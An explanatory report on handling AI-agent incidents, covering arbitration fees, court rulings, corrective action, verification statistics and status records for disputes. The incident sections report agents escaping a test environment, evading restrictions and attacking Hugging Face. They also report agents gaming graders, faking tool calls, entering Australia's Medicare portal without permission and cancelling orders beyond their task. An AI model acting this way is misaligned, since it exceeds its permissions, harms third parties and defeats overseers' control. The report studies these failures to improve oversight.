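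The draft contradicts itself on what happens if the arbitrators miss their four-hour deadline. Under its table of settings, the buyer gets a refund, so the supplier of the report would lose $800 because the arbitrators were slow. The text instead recommends holding the money and assigning the case to a new panel, and it forbids treating a missed deadline as a ruling on the merits. The rule in the text is better, because an automatic refund could let a dishonest buyer profit from overloading the arbitrators. Two companies that want to use ADRP should write the rule they prefer into their agreement.

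### Who controls the arbitrators, and who can afford to object

SwarmSync decides who is on the list of arbitrators. The system then picks a panel from the list at random, in a way that outsiders can verify, so neither party can choose a friendly one. But if the list is biased, the panels will still be biased. Stone acknowledges that a single operator could dominate the list and postpones a decentralised alternative to a later version.

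Forfeited fees create another conflict of interest. They may help fund the pool of arbitrators, which could then gain when the people who file disputes lose. An independent body could hold the fees or give them to charity.

The AI arbitrators on a middle-tier panel may also make the same errors as one another, as model judges often do. The draft recommends drawing arbitrators from different model providers and auditing a random sample of rulings. The audits would help if someone other than SwarmSync did them.

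The filing fee discourages people from making dozens of baseless claims to harass a supplier. It probably wouldn't deter the buyer of the $800 report from seeking a full refund. If the buyer expects a failed claim to cost $40, the claim is worth making with any chance of success above about 5%, ignoring the arbitrators' pay and staff time.

The fee is a bigger obstacle to small claims about large jobs, because it depends on the value of the whole job. A buyer who wants $60 back for one missing chapter must pay $80 to file. If the buyer wins the $60 and forfeits half of the fee, the buyer gains only $20. Charging a percentage of the disputed amount would be fairer.

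The definition of a frivolous claim is also too broad. It covers any losing claim filed without new evidence, but a buyer who thinks a report is poor may need no evidence beyond the report itself. That buyer could lose the whole $80 over an honest difference of opinion.

To limit spam, Stone also suggests that no principal should dispute more than 0.5% of its transactions in any 30 days. A business would then need 200 transactions in that period to file one dispute. A company that hires an agent twice a month would pay into escrow without being able to dispute anything. Any such limit needs an exception for businesses with few transactions.

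In consumer credit, by contrast, the CFPB's commentary on Regulation Z warns card issuers against charges that might discourage people from reporting errors in good faith. Businesses can more reasonably agree to a fee by contract, but a small firm dealing with a large platform may have little choice about the terms.

ADRP also has no track record. The draft calls for a 90-day trial before launch. Its open questions include the fees, the deadlines and whether courts will enforce the arbitration agreement.

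### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled in February 2024 on a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

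Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal rejected this, since the chatbot was part of the airline's website and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat, so he could prove what the chatbot had told him.

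The ruling favors customers, but its reach is limited because other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal and the chatbot only gave information. The retailer's agent in the invented case acted on the order itself, which should make it even harder for the retailer to deny responsibility.

A seller who did nothing wrong may be able to keep the benefit of a machine's mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency platform caused automated trades at about 250 times the market price. The platform cancelled them the next day, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. The majority judged the seller's knowledge of the mistake by what its programmer knew, and concluded that he didn't know enough to invalidate the trades.

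That reasoning would help the shoe shop, which didn't know the shopper had set a $120 limit. But the trading programs in the case always gave the same output for the same input. An AI agent may do something its developer never considered, so the developer's knowledge is a less useful guide to what the agent's owner intended.

In a later case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplied screening software to employers. The judge accepted that Workday could count as the employers' agent in the legal sense, but the ruling did not establish that Workday had discriminated. Employment law differs from the law on purchases, but the decision shows that a supplier can't always leave legal responsibility for its software to its customers.

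In the invented case of the cancelled order, suppose the customer still wants the goods and agrees to a new charge of $240. Meanwhile, they have spent $35 renting a replacement. Their bank can't help, because the retailer didn't charge them the $35 and they approved the $240. American Express's cover wouldn't apply either, because the agent worked for the retailer, not the customer. The retailer should pay the $35 because its agent went beyond its task. It can then try to recover the money from the firm that built the agent, if their contract allows this, but the customer shouldn't have to wait for the result.

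## Finding and correcting the cause

The customer in the invented case now has the goods, a correct charge and $35 for the rental, but the agent can still cancel someone else's order. Quality managers call repairing a single result a *correction* and removing its cause a *corrective action*. A company can easily stop after the correction because nobody is complaining by then.

*AI-on-AI Incidents*, an article from JAMS, a company that provides mediators and arbitrators, points out that even a large damages award doesn't by itself prevent the next incident.

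### From containment to verification

Quality managers and incident teams use different terms but follow much the same steps. In the invented case, the steps might look like this:

1. *Contain the fault.* The retailer stops the agent from cancelling any order. Staff handle genuine cancellation requests by hand for now.
2. *Describe the failure.* In 34 of 9,000 address changes, the agent also cancelled and refunded the order although nobody had asked it to. All 34 parcels were already packed. The agent handled 1,700 requests for packed parcels, so it failed in 2% of them.
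3. *Find the causes.* Staff work out what triggers the cancellation and what allows it to go through.
4. *Choose an action.* It should remove a cause or block its effect.
5. *Assign an owner and a date.* The manager of the order system must finish by 20 March.
6. *Verify the effect.* Staff test whether the cancellations have stopped and whether the change has caused new problems.

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for organisations that develop or use AI, covers most of these steps. It also requires the organisation to determine whether similar failures exist or could occur, review whether its action worked, and keep evidence of the result. But the clause doesn't specify how to test whether the action worked. It also doesn't require a named owner or a deadline, so a company should add both.

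NIST SP 800-61 revision 3, the US government's 2025 guidance on cybersecurity incidents, treats improvement as continuous, so a team should act on each lesson as soon as it learns it. The previous edition put lessons learned in a final phase, after recovery. Acting early suits agents well, because a faulty agent can repeat its mistake thousands of times while people finish a report. The guidance also covers preserving evidence and checking restored systems before they return to normal use.

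The US rules for medical devices are stricter. Since 2 February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. A manufacturer must take corrective action without undue delay and verify that it doesn't make the device less safe or impair its performance. The retailer's fix could also cause harm, though on a smaller scale, since blocking every cancellation would protect the 34 customers but frustrate everyone who wants to cancel.

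The device rules don't apply to a shop, and the other two documents are voluntary unless a contract or another law requires them.

### Causes specific to agents

Staff couldn't explain the cancellation from the original record because the retailer hadn't stored the address-change tool's response. They start storing these responses, then replay requests for packed orders on a copy of the order system. In 1,000 replays, the agent cancels 20 orders. In all 20 cases, the tool had changed the address on the order and returned a warning that the parcel's label still showed the old one.

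The warning may appear in the agent's reasoning trace, but an experiment is better evidence. Staff replay another 1,000 requests with the warning removed, and the agent cancels nothing. The warning therefore triggers the fault, but other conditions, such as the agent's permission to cancel orders, allow the fault to do damage.

This table lists six kinds of cause to check, with invented examples. A *grader* is the program or model that scores an agent's work in training or testing.

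| Possible cause | Example | Matching action | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The policy doesn't mention packed parcels | Tell the agent to pass them to the warehouse | Replay requests for packed orders |
| Permissions | The agent can cancel and refund during an address change | Remove both permissions for this task | Attempt each action and confirm that the system refuses |
| Tools | The tool warns about the label but can't replace it | Add a function that orders a new label | Check the label that the warehouse prints |
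| Model version | An update changed how the agent responds to warnings | Go back to the earlier version | Replay the same requests on both versions |
| Missing checkpoint | Nobody has to approve a cancellation | Require approval first | Confirm that the agent waits for an answer |
| Faulty grader | The supplier's test checks only the address | Add "order still active" to the test | Confirm that the grader fails all 34 bad outcomes |

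Faulty graders can teach an agent to misbehave. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original, and the grader gave it a good score, which made similar behaviour more likely.

In the invented case, the previous model version fails about as often, so the update didn't cause the failures. The manager removes the agent's permissions to cancel and refund when it handles address changes, and adds the function for new labels. Better instructions would help too, but the permission change protects customers even when the agent ignores its instructions.

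### Why a better prompt is not yet a fix

Improving the prompt and retraining staff are popular corrective actions because they are quick and don't require software changes. They may reduce errors, but the agent or employee can still make the same mistake.

Clear instructions can fail badly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test that required them to exploit a particular weakness in a program, and their instructions ruled out any other approach. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents discussed this restriction extensively and went to great lengths to get around it.

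But prompts can also have a large effect. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave models the system prompt and surrounding software that its customers use, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by more than 99%. OpenAI changed the prompt and software together, so the result doesn't show how much the prompt contributed. A company can't tell from reading a new prompt whether it will have a large effect or almost none.

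Reminders to staff have the same weakness. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants still missed most of the silent defects despite a warning that the automatic checks were basic. A company that retrains its reviewers should plant known errors in the work they check, both before and after the training, and compare how many they catch.

### How many clean runs are enough

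Suppose the retailer had changed only the prompt, and the agent then handled 20 replays without cancelling anything. At the old failure rate of 2%, this would happen about two times in three by luck alone (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

With n independent replays, the chance of seeing no failures at the old rate is 0.98ⁿ. A common standard is to reject the old rate once this chance falls below 5%:

0.98¹⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0503  
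0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.0493

The retailer therefore needs 149 consecutive clean replays. If one fails, staff should find out why before they start counting again. Otherwise, they could keep restarting until they get 149 clean replays by luck.

After n clean runs, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible is about 3/n, provided p is small. This rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3.

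| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would mean in 1,700 packed orders |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 2% | 34 |
| 300 | 1% | 17 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 3 |

149 clean runs are enough to reject a failure rate of 2%, but they can't show that the fault is gone. If the new prompt had only halved the rate to 1%, the agent would still pass all 149 runs about 22% of the time. That risk of missing the fault may be acceptable for a $240 order that the retailer can reinstate, but it wouldn't be for an agent that handles medicines.

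Trying many fixes also weakens the test. A useless change has a 4.9% chance of passing a 149-run test, so if a team tests ten useless prompts this way, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

The retailer's actual fix is easier to verify because it doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. A tester can attempt a cancellation through every route the agent has and confirm that the order system blocks it. Replays are still useful, because an agent that can't cancel an order might do something else, such as restore the old address. Staff should check each replay against all the acceptance criteria, instead of looking only for cancellations.

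### What breaks independence

The calculation assumes that one run's result doesn't affect or predict another's. Replays often violate this assumption:

- The agent remembers earlier runs, or finds changes that they left in the order system.
- The software returns a stored answer instead of running the model again.
- Staff replay a handful of orders many times each.

The last problem, and the easiest to overlook, is that replays of the same order tend to give similar results. The formula that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies to panels of models gives a rough estimate of how many independent runs the replays are equivalent to. With 150 runs on 15 orders, each order has 10 replays. If the correlation between them is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 2.7 independent runs per order, or about 41 in total. The highest plausible failure rate is then about 7%, far above the 2% that the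 retailer wanted to rule out.

A related mistake is testing a fix on the same cases that helped staff write it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes rules for agents that modify their own prompts or tools, and the rules also suit fixes made by people. Under these rules, the team stops editing the fix, then tests it on fresh cases. If a result leads the team to change the fix again, those cases no longer count as fresh, and the team tests the new version on others.

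Lonkar also requires the team to decide in advance how much improvement it needs and how much loss it will accept elsewhere. The team should measure that loss against a fixed earlier version. If each update may lose one percentage point against the previous one, five updates could make the agent five points worse without any of them failing the test. The team should also check the grader, because a fix may change the agent's style in a way that raises its scores without improving its work.

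These rules require a lot of test data, and Lonkar tested the method in a statistical simulation, not on a real agent. The rules also can't guarantee that the test cases resemble live work. Lonkar therefore recommends a limited release first, since restoring the old configuration doesn't undo what the agent has already done to customers. The retailer could let the revised agent handle one packed order in ten and have staff check each result.

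### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their joint investigation.

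OpenAI's timeline includes an earlier fix that didn't work. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents in an evaluation that were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the service failed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents found a new way to communicate and reach the internet on 8 July. They compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

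The early-July repairs dealt with particular weaknesses, but the agents still had a reason to look for others. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and some had learned in training to pass notes to one another. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

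The two August reports differ in what their authors could see and what they set out to examine:

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own staff, with outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike | Six days on site; could request data but not search OpenAI's systems |
| Main evidence | Internal security records and reviews of millions of model runs | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
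| Period | Precursors from April, the attack and the response | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Apparent aim of the attack | To find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked |
| OpenAI's fixes | Describes them | Outside the agreed scope |

Both reports conclude that an internal research model drove most of the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, also took part. They agree that the agents communicated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that impossible tasks contributed to the agents' behaviour. This agreement is useful, but the reports aren't fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and used the outside investigation in its own report.

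The right fix depends on what the agents were trying to do, which is disputed. If they were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. If they were trying to fool the scorer, it should also remove impossible tasks and make the scoring harder to manipulate. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's plan includes training models not to exploit weak graders, but no commitment to screen out impossible tasks.

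Wijk and colleagues describe several limits of their work. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note. They couldn't run the research model themselves. Because there was so much text to read, they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, though the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

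In July, OpenAI stopped the evaluation and cut the affected service off from its research environment. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models, but six days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. This shows why someone should check that containment is complete after ordering it.

The longer-term changes are harder to assess. Under "Changes made", OpenAI lists some measures as requirements already in force, such as stronger isolation for high-risk code. It lists others as work in progress, including a tool to halt evaluations across the company and a framework for escalating misbehaviour. The plan describes what each measure is for, but not who is responsible for it or when they must finish.

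OpenAI also reports that, in its own tests, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tested. These tests used the incident that prompted the changes, so they are weak evidence of how the changes would handle a different failure. CrowdStrike helped validate key findings of the investigation, but neither report includes an outside test of the completed fixes.

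A fuller investigation would help. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that outsiders investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

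### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to 18 June. Government documents put it early on 19 June, which is the same moment in Australian time.

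In late November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the delays. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, until 10 September. The team sent its report to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see it until the next afternoon.

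The delays have different causes, so no single fix would remove them all:

| Delay | Length | Change promised or under consideration by December |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's record of it | Nearly 8 weeks | OpenAI monitors models in real time during testing |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | About 4 weeks | The government considers a deadline for reporting |
| From the email to someone reading it | Almost 36 hours | National standards specify how companies report |
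| From the email to the Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials | 9 days | The government improves how it shares information about incidents |

OpenAI described the first change at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the new monitoring allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another case of unauthorised access. If he is right, OpenAI was reporting such incidents faster but not yet preventing them.

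The government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Press reports disagree about whether AI companies will have to report hacks. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that they will. But the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the review itself created no new duty and set no start date.

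The government also plans an AI safety regulator. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six duties it may impose on AI companies, including reporting incidents promptly and having models independently assessed. Ministers hoped to introduce a bill by the end of the year. On 1 December, Information Age reported on the documents and still expected legislation in 2027.

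An outsider can't judge whether these changes match the causes, because the government published the recommendations but not the findings. Services Australia helped carry out the review, although its own inbox was part of the problem. Its involvement gave the reviewers useful knowledge of what happened, but an independent body should check the result. By 1 December, the public record consisted mostly of commitments, and the main evidence of any improvement was OpenAI's own account of its monitoring.

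### Should the review assign blame?

In a *blameless review*, reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask why their decision made sense to them at the time. For example, OpenAI staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. If the company had simply punished them, the next people on call might have stopped every run at the first alarm or kept quiet about a mistake. In a blameless review, reviewers would ask what the staff could see, who had the authority to stop the run, and what the rules required. OpenAI has since changed the rule, and expects teams on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

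The best-known precedent is in aviation, where pilots and other staff in the US have been able to report safety problems to a confidential system run by NASA since 1976. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. People report much more when they won't lose their licence for an honest account, and investigators can then find hazards before anyone is hurt.

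Critics object that a blameless review can let a company avoid responsibility. If every failure is blamed on "the process", nobody has to answer to the person who was harmed, and executives who ignored warnings get the same protection as a junior employee who misread a screen. The company also usually writes the review. JAMS observes that the organisation best able to explain an incident has every incentive to describe its own decisions favourably, even when it acts in good faith.

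Outside investigators feel some of this pressure too. Wijk and colleagues admit that their drafting and redaction choices were influenced by a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting independent researchers. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators have a reason to be gentle if the company can decline to invite them back. A public body with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to be gentle.

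The two aims are compatible if different people pursue them. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents to find their causes, and the law bars its reports from use as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts and regulators decide separately who is responsible. The retailer could similarly let its staff speak freely in the review while remaining fully liable to the 34 customers. The manager in charge of the fix would still be accountable for finishing it on time.

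Protection for honest mistakes shouldn't cover concealment or ignoring a known fault. Australia may adopt a version of this rule. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (2026) reports that companies are likely to get some protection from penalties if they report in time, and that the government is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by AI models. The government had not announced the reporting period when it accepted the recommendations, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's four-week delay would have counted as timely.

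## Closing a case and recording lasting disagreement

By 16 March, the retailer in the invented case has completed the customer's remedy, but the function that orders new parcel labels isn't ready. If the retailer's software offers only "open" and "closed", a clerk has to pick a misleading status. A later reader may take "open" to mean that the customer is still waiting for something, or "closed" to mean that the retailer has removed the cause. Neither status shows that someone still disputes the result.

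Auditors and accident investigators have the same problem, because a recommendation can end in many ways besides someone carrying it out.

### Three schemes for recording an ending

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, gives each of its recommendations one of three statuses. GAO (2008) explains them in a report on its recommendations to the Department of Defense. A recommendation is *open* while the department may still act, is planning to act, or has done only part of the work. It is *closed-implemented* once the department has done the work or met the recommendation's intent by other means. It is *closed-not implemented* if the department does not intend to act, or if circumstances have changed and the recommendation is no longer valid.

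Recording whether a closed recommendation was implemented makes a real difference. GAO made 2,726 recommendations to the department in fiscal years 2001 to 2007 and had closed 1,968 of them by October 2008. The department had implemented 1,682 of those but not the other 286, or about one in seven. The "not implemented" label doesn't separate recommendations the department refused from those that events had made irrelevant.

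US inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, distinguish a decision from its completion. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* defines a *management decision* as management's evaluation of an audit's findings and its final decision on how to respond. *Final action* is the completion of everything management decided was necessary. Agencies have six months from the audit report to make the decision and 12 months to complete the action. If they miss the second deadline, the inspector general must list the matter in every semiannual report until they finish.

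The terms that separate agreeing to act from finishing the work can confuse outsiders. Ukraine Oversight's *Recommendations Tracker* calls a recommendation "open and resolved" if the agency has agreed to act but hasn't finished. Most people would take "resolved" to mean that the problem is gone. HUD OIG's *Recommendation Dashboard*, from the inspector general for the US housing department, counts "resolved or closed" recommendations in a single "closed" column, which includes 277 of the 292 recommendations from 2019. If "resolved" means the same there as in the Ukraine tracker, some of the 277 may be unfinished.

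The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has the most detailed scheme of the three. The table below lists its main statuses, as NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines them, and shows how the other two sets of definitions apply to the same situations.

| What has happened | GAO | Inspectors general | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient hasn't replied yet | Open | No management decision | Open: await response |
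| The recipient has replied, but the Board hasn't approved an evaluation | Open | Management decision | Open: response received |
| The recipient plans to follow the recommendation | Open | Management decision | Open: acceptable response |
| The recipient plans something else that would meet the aim | Open | Management decision | Open: acceptable alternate response |
| The recipient refuses or is too slow, and the Board keeps pressing | Open, or closed-not implemented if it has no intention of acting | Final action, if management decided that nothing was necessary | Open: unacceptable response |
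| The recipient did what the Board recommended | Closed-implemented | Final action | Closed: acceptable action |
| The recipient did more than that | Closed-implemented | Final action | Closed: exceeds recommended action |
| The recipient met the aim in another way | Closed-implemented | Final action | Closed: acceptable alternate action |
| The recipient refuses, and further argument would be pointless | Closed-not implemented | Final action | Closed: unacceptable action |
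| The recipient never replied | No specific status | No management decision | Closed: unacceptable action, no response received |
| The recipient persuaded the Board that the recommendation was wrong | Closed-not implemented | Final action | Closed: reconsidered |
| Events removed the need for it | Closed-not implemented | Final action, if management decided that nothing was necessary | Closed: no longer applicable |
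| A better recommendation replaced it | No specific status | No specific status | Closed: superseded |

When the NTSB replaces a recommendation, it can also record whether the recipient's response had been acceptable up to then. Replacing the recommendation therefore doesn't erase a company's poor response from the record.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that in 2025 the Board issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable. It also lists 14 urgent recommendations issued and 3 closed. Subtracting the closures from 131 wouldn't give the number still open, because a recommendation to three companies counts once when issued but can count as three closures. Most recommendations also take several years to close, so many of the 2025 closures must concern older ones. The summary has no figures for other endings, such as "reconsidered" and "superseded".

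### When "complete" means that nothing changed

Under the inspectors-general definitions, if management concludes that no action is necessary, final action occurs as soon as it makes that decision. An office that treats final action as closure can therefore close a case even though nothing has changed. Suppose auditors advise a retailer to stop its agent from issuing refunds, and a manager replies the same afternoon that the present arrangement is fine. Final action is complete that afternoon, well within the 12 months, and the agent can still issue refunds.

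The rule has a reasonable purpose, because auditors are sometimes wrong and managers need a way to reject a bad recommendation without leaving it open forever. The law also makes some of these outcomes visible. Agencies must report the value of the recommendations they completed separately from the value of those they later decided not to carry out. They must also report the money they recovered separately from the money they wrote off.

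The printed text of the law also requires inspectors general to report any significant management decision they disagree with. According to the notes beneath it, a 2022 amendment replaces that item with a more general duty to report on management decisions. This is a pity, because a report that management decided to do nothing is much more informative if it adds that the auditor objects.

Another provision handles inaction better. It requires the heads of five financial agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, either to address each deficiency their inspector general identifies or to certify to both houses of Congress that no action is necessary or appropriate. A company that uses agents could do this on a smaller scale by making "no action needed" a separate status, recorded with a manager's name and reasons.

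### What evidence a closure needs

Even a good set of labels fails if people apply them without checking. GAO's *Audit Resolution* (1992) reviewed 34 audit recommendations at NASA and three government departments and found problems with 28. The agencies had closed 18 without adequately documenting that the corrective action was complete, and 8 without completing it.

GAO partly blamed outdated federal guidance, which didn't explain when to close a recommendation or how much documentation was enough. The government had already begun revising that guidance, so these numbers don't describe how agencies work now. They weren't a precise estimate even then, because they covered only 34 recommendations. Managers were claiming credit for finished work without having been told what proof to keep, which could easily happen in a company too.

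GAO's procedure in 2008 was stricter. Its staff updated the status of each recommendation at least once a year, and could interview officials, obtain documents or look in the agency's databases. If they reported a recommendation as implemented, a senior executive and a separate quality office reviewed the claim. At the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, staff evaluate each response and the Board votes on the status. A plan counts as acceptable only if it includes a written timetable.

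The evidence has to support the label given to a closed case. In September 2022, a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. The NTSB found that a missing lock ring had let part of the tail's control system separate in flight. In April 2026, it closed three recommendations after the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, revised the maintenance manual and sent a warning to operators. Mechanics must now replace the ring whenever they repair or take apart the mechanism. The new manual is good evidence that the manufacturer did what the Board asked, but it can't show that every mechanic follows it.

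The retailer should likewise record "in place" when someone changes the agent, and "verified" only after the tests described in the previous section.

A case can also end because people stop tracking it. Wray (2015), in *Implementing Solutions*, told a Senate subcommittee that GAO generally stopped tracking open recommendations after four years, so nobody could tell how many older ones agencies had never implemented. GAO's *Recommendations* gives an implementation rate of about 75% over four years, which leaves about a quarter not implemented. A company that stops tracking a case should record that it did so, because a later reader may otherwise assume that someone dealt with the problem.

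### How records carry disagreement

A ruling determines what the company must do, but people may still disagree with it. The losing side may have a good point that the reviewer didn't accept, and a later reader may need to know about it. Credit files, vulnerability records and audit reports each preserve such disagreement in a different way.

**Credit files.** When a US consumer disputes an entry in their credit file, the credit bureau must conduct a reasonable reinvestigation free of charge, normally within 30 days, under the U.S. Code's *Subchapter III — Credit Reporting Agencies* (2025). The bureau then records the current status of the information or deletes it. If this doesn't settle the dispute, the consumer can add a brief statement. Later reports that contain the entry must note the dispute and include the statement or a clear and accurate summary.

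A lender who reads the credit report sees the debt together with the consumer's statement disputing it. The lender doesn't see the bureau's evidence or its reasons for keeping the entry, and a lender that relies on an automated score may never read the statement. The consumer doesn't fully control the statement's text. FindLaw reproduces a reply to a man who complained that a bureau had altered the capitalisation, punctuation and paragraphs of his statement.

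A statement is also a poor substitute for a proper investigation. *Automated Injustice*, a report by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, called the bureaus' investigations "automated and perfunctory". It lists typical errors such as mixing up two people's files and assigning a debt to the wrong person. A consumer with someone else's debt on file needs the bureau to delete it, because a statement disputing the debt may not be enough to get them a loan. The criticism came nearly 40 years after Congress passed the law in 1970 and may not describe the bureaus today.

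CVE is a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. Many of the organisations that create its records, called numbering authorities, also make the products concerned. Disputes are common enough that the catalogue has a formal procedure for them. For example, a researcher may report a flaw while the supplier insists the program works as intended, and neither can prove it.

Under the CVE Program's (2022) policy, a person disputing a record sends reasons, preferably with evidence, to the numbering authority responsible for it. The authority has three business days to acknowledge the dispute and five more to decide it, though it can ask for extra time. Either side can appeal the decision to higher levels of the program, up to the Council of Roots, which chooses its cases and whose decisions are final. If the dispute is valid but the responsible authority still won't change the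 record, a different authority adds a "disputed" tag and the reasons to it.

The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require an explanation with every "disputed" tag. Program members who display the record must show both the tag and the explanation. Rejection is a separate status that also requires an explanation. It applies, for example, to a record that is a duplicate or describes a flaw that turns out not to exist. A security team can therefore tell a record that people disagree about from one that was a mistake.

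A "disputed" tag on a CVE record can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE program's podcast, We Speak CVE. *All American CVE Rejects*, by the security company runZero, counted 126 records from 2023 that were still under dispute and 17 that numbering authorities had rejected after a dispute. The count shows that many disagreements last, but not how often someone removed the tag because the original record was right.

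Audit reports commonly include management's written response next to the auditors' findings. In it, managers state whether they accept each finding, why they object if they don't, and what they plan to do. A later reader learns more from this than from a tag, because both arguments are on the page. But the response records only what managers intended when they wrote it, so the reader still needs a current status to learn whether they did what they planned.

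Outsiders can also have a right of reply. Under a 2022 amendment in the notes to Title 5, a business or non-governmental organisation named in an inspector general's report has 30 days after publication to send a written response. The inspector general must attach it to the report and update the online version, but may remove non-public information from the response. An organisation that refused to help with the audit loses the right to reply.

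A consumer can add a statement without winning the dispute, but someone who wants a CVE record changed or tagged has to persuade a numbering authority or a higher body that the objection is valid. Both practices are useful for disputes about agents. Every party should be able to add a short statement, since it takes little effort and does little harm. A "disputed" tag should need a reviewer's approval because it can do more damage. A company might stop paying a supplier or relying on a report that carries the tag.

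The format also matters, because other software may read the record. CVE used to put the word "disputed" at the start of a record's description and a short note at the end, as the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues* describes. A program might miss text that a person would notice. VulDB, a vulnerability database, now stores the dispute in a separate field that programs can query, and publishes the reasons. A retailer's agent looking up a customer's history needs to find a dispute as easily as a person would.

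### A status scheme for agent disputes

The scheme below combines these practices in a new way, and nobody has tested it. It records the ruling, the remedy, the corrective action and each party's position in separate fields, so that readers can see when one has progressed and another hasn't.

| Field | Possible entries | Who may enter the final result | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Pending; outcome stands; overturned; partly overturned; undecidable; withdrawn | The reviewer, or the challenger for a withdrawal | The written ruling, or the challenger's own message |
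| Remedy | None owed; owed; complete; complete by an agreed alternative; declined by the affected person; impossible; refused by the principal | The reviewer, after asking the affected person | Records from the systems involved, and the person's answer |
| Corrective action | Undecided; planned; in place; verified; verified alternative; no action needed; refused; no longer applicable; superseded; no longer tracked | Someone outside the team responsible for the fix | Test results or, if nobody acted, the reasons and the name of the person who decided |
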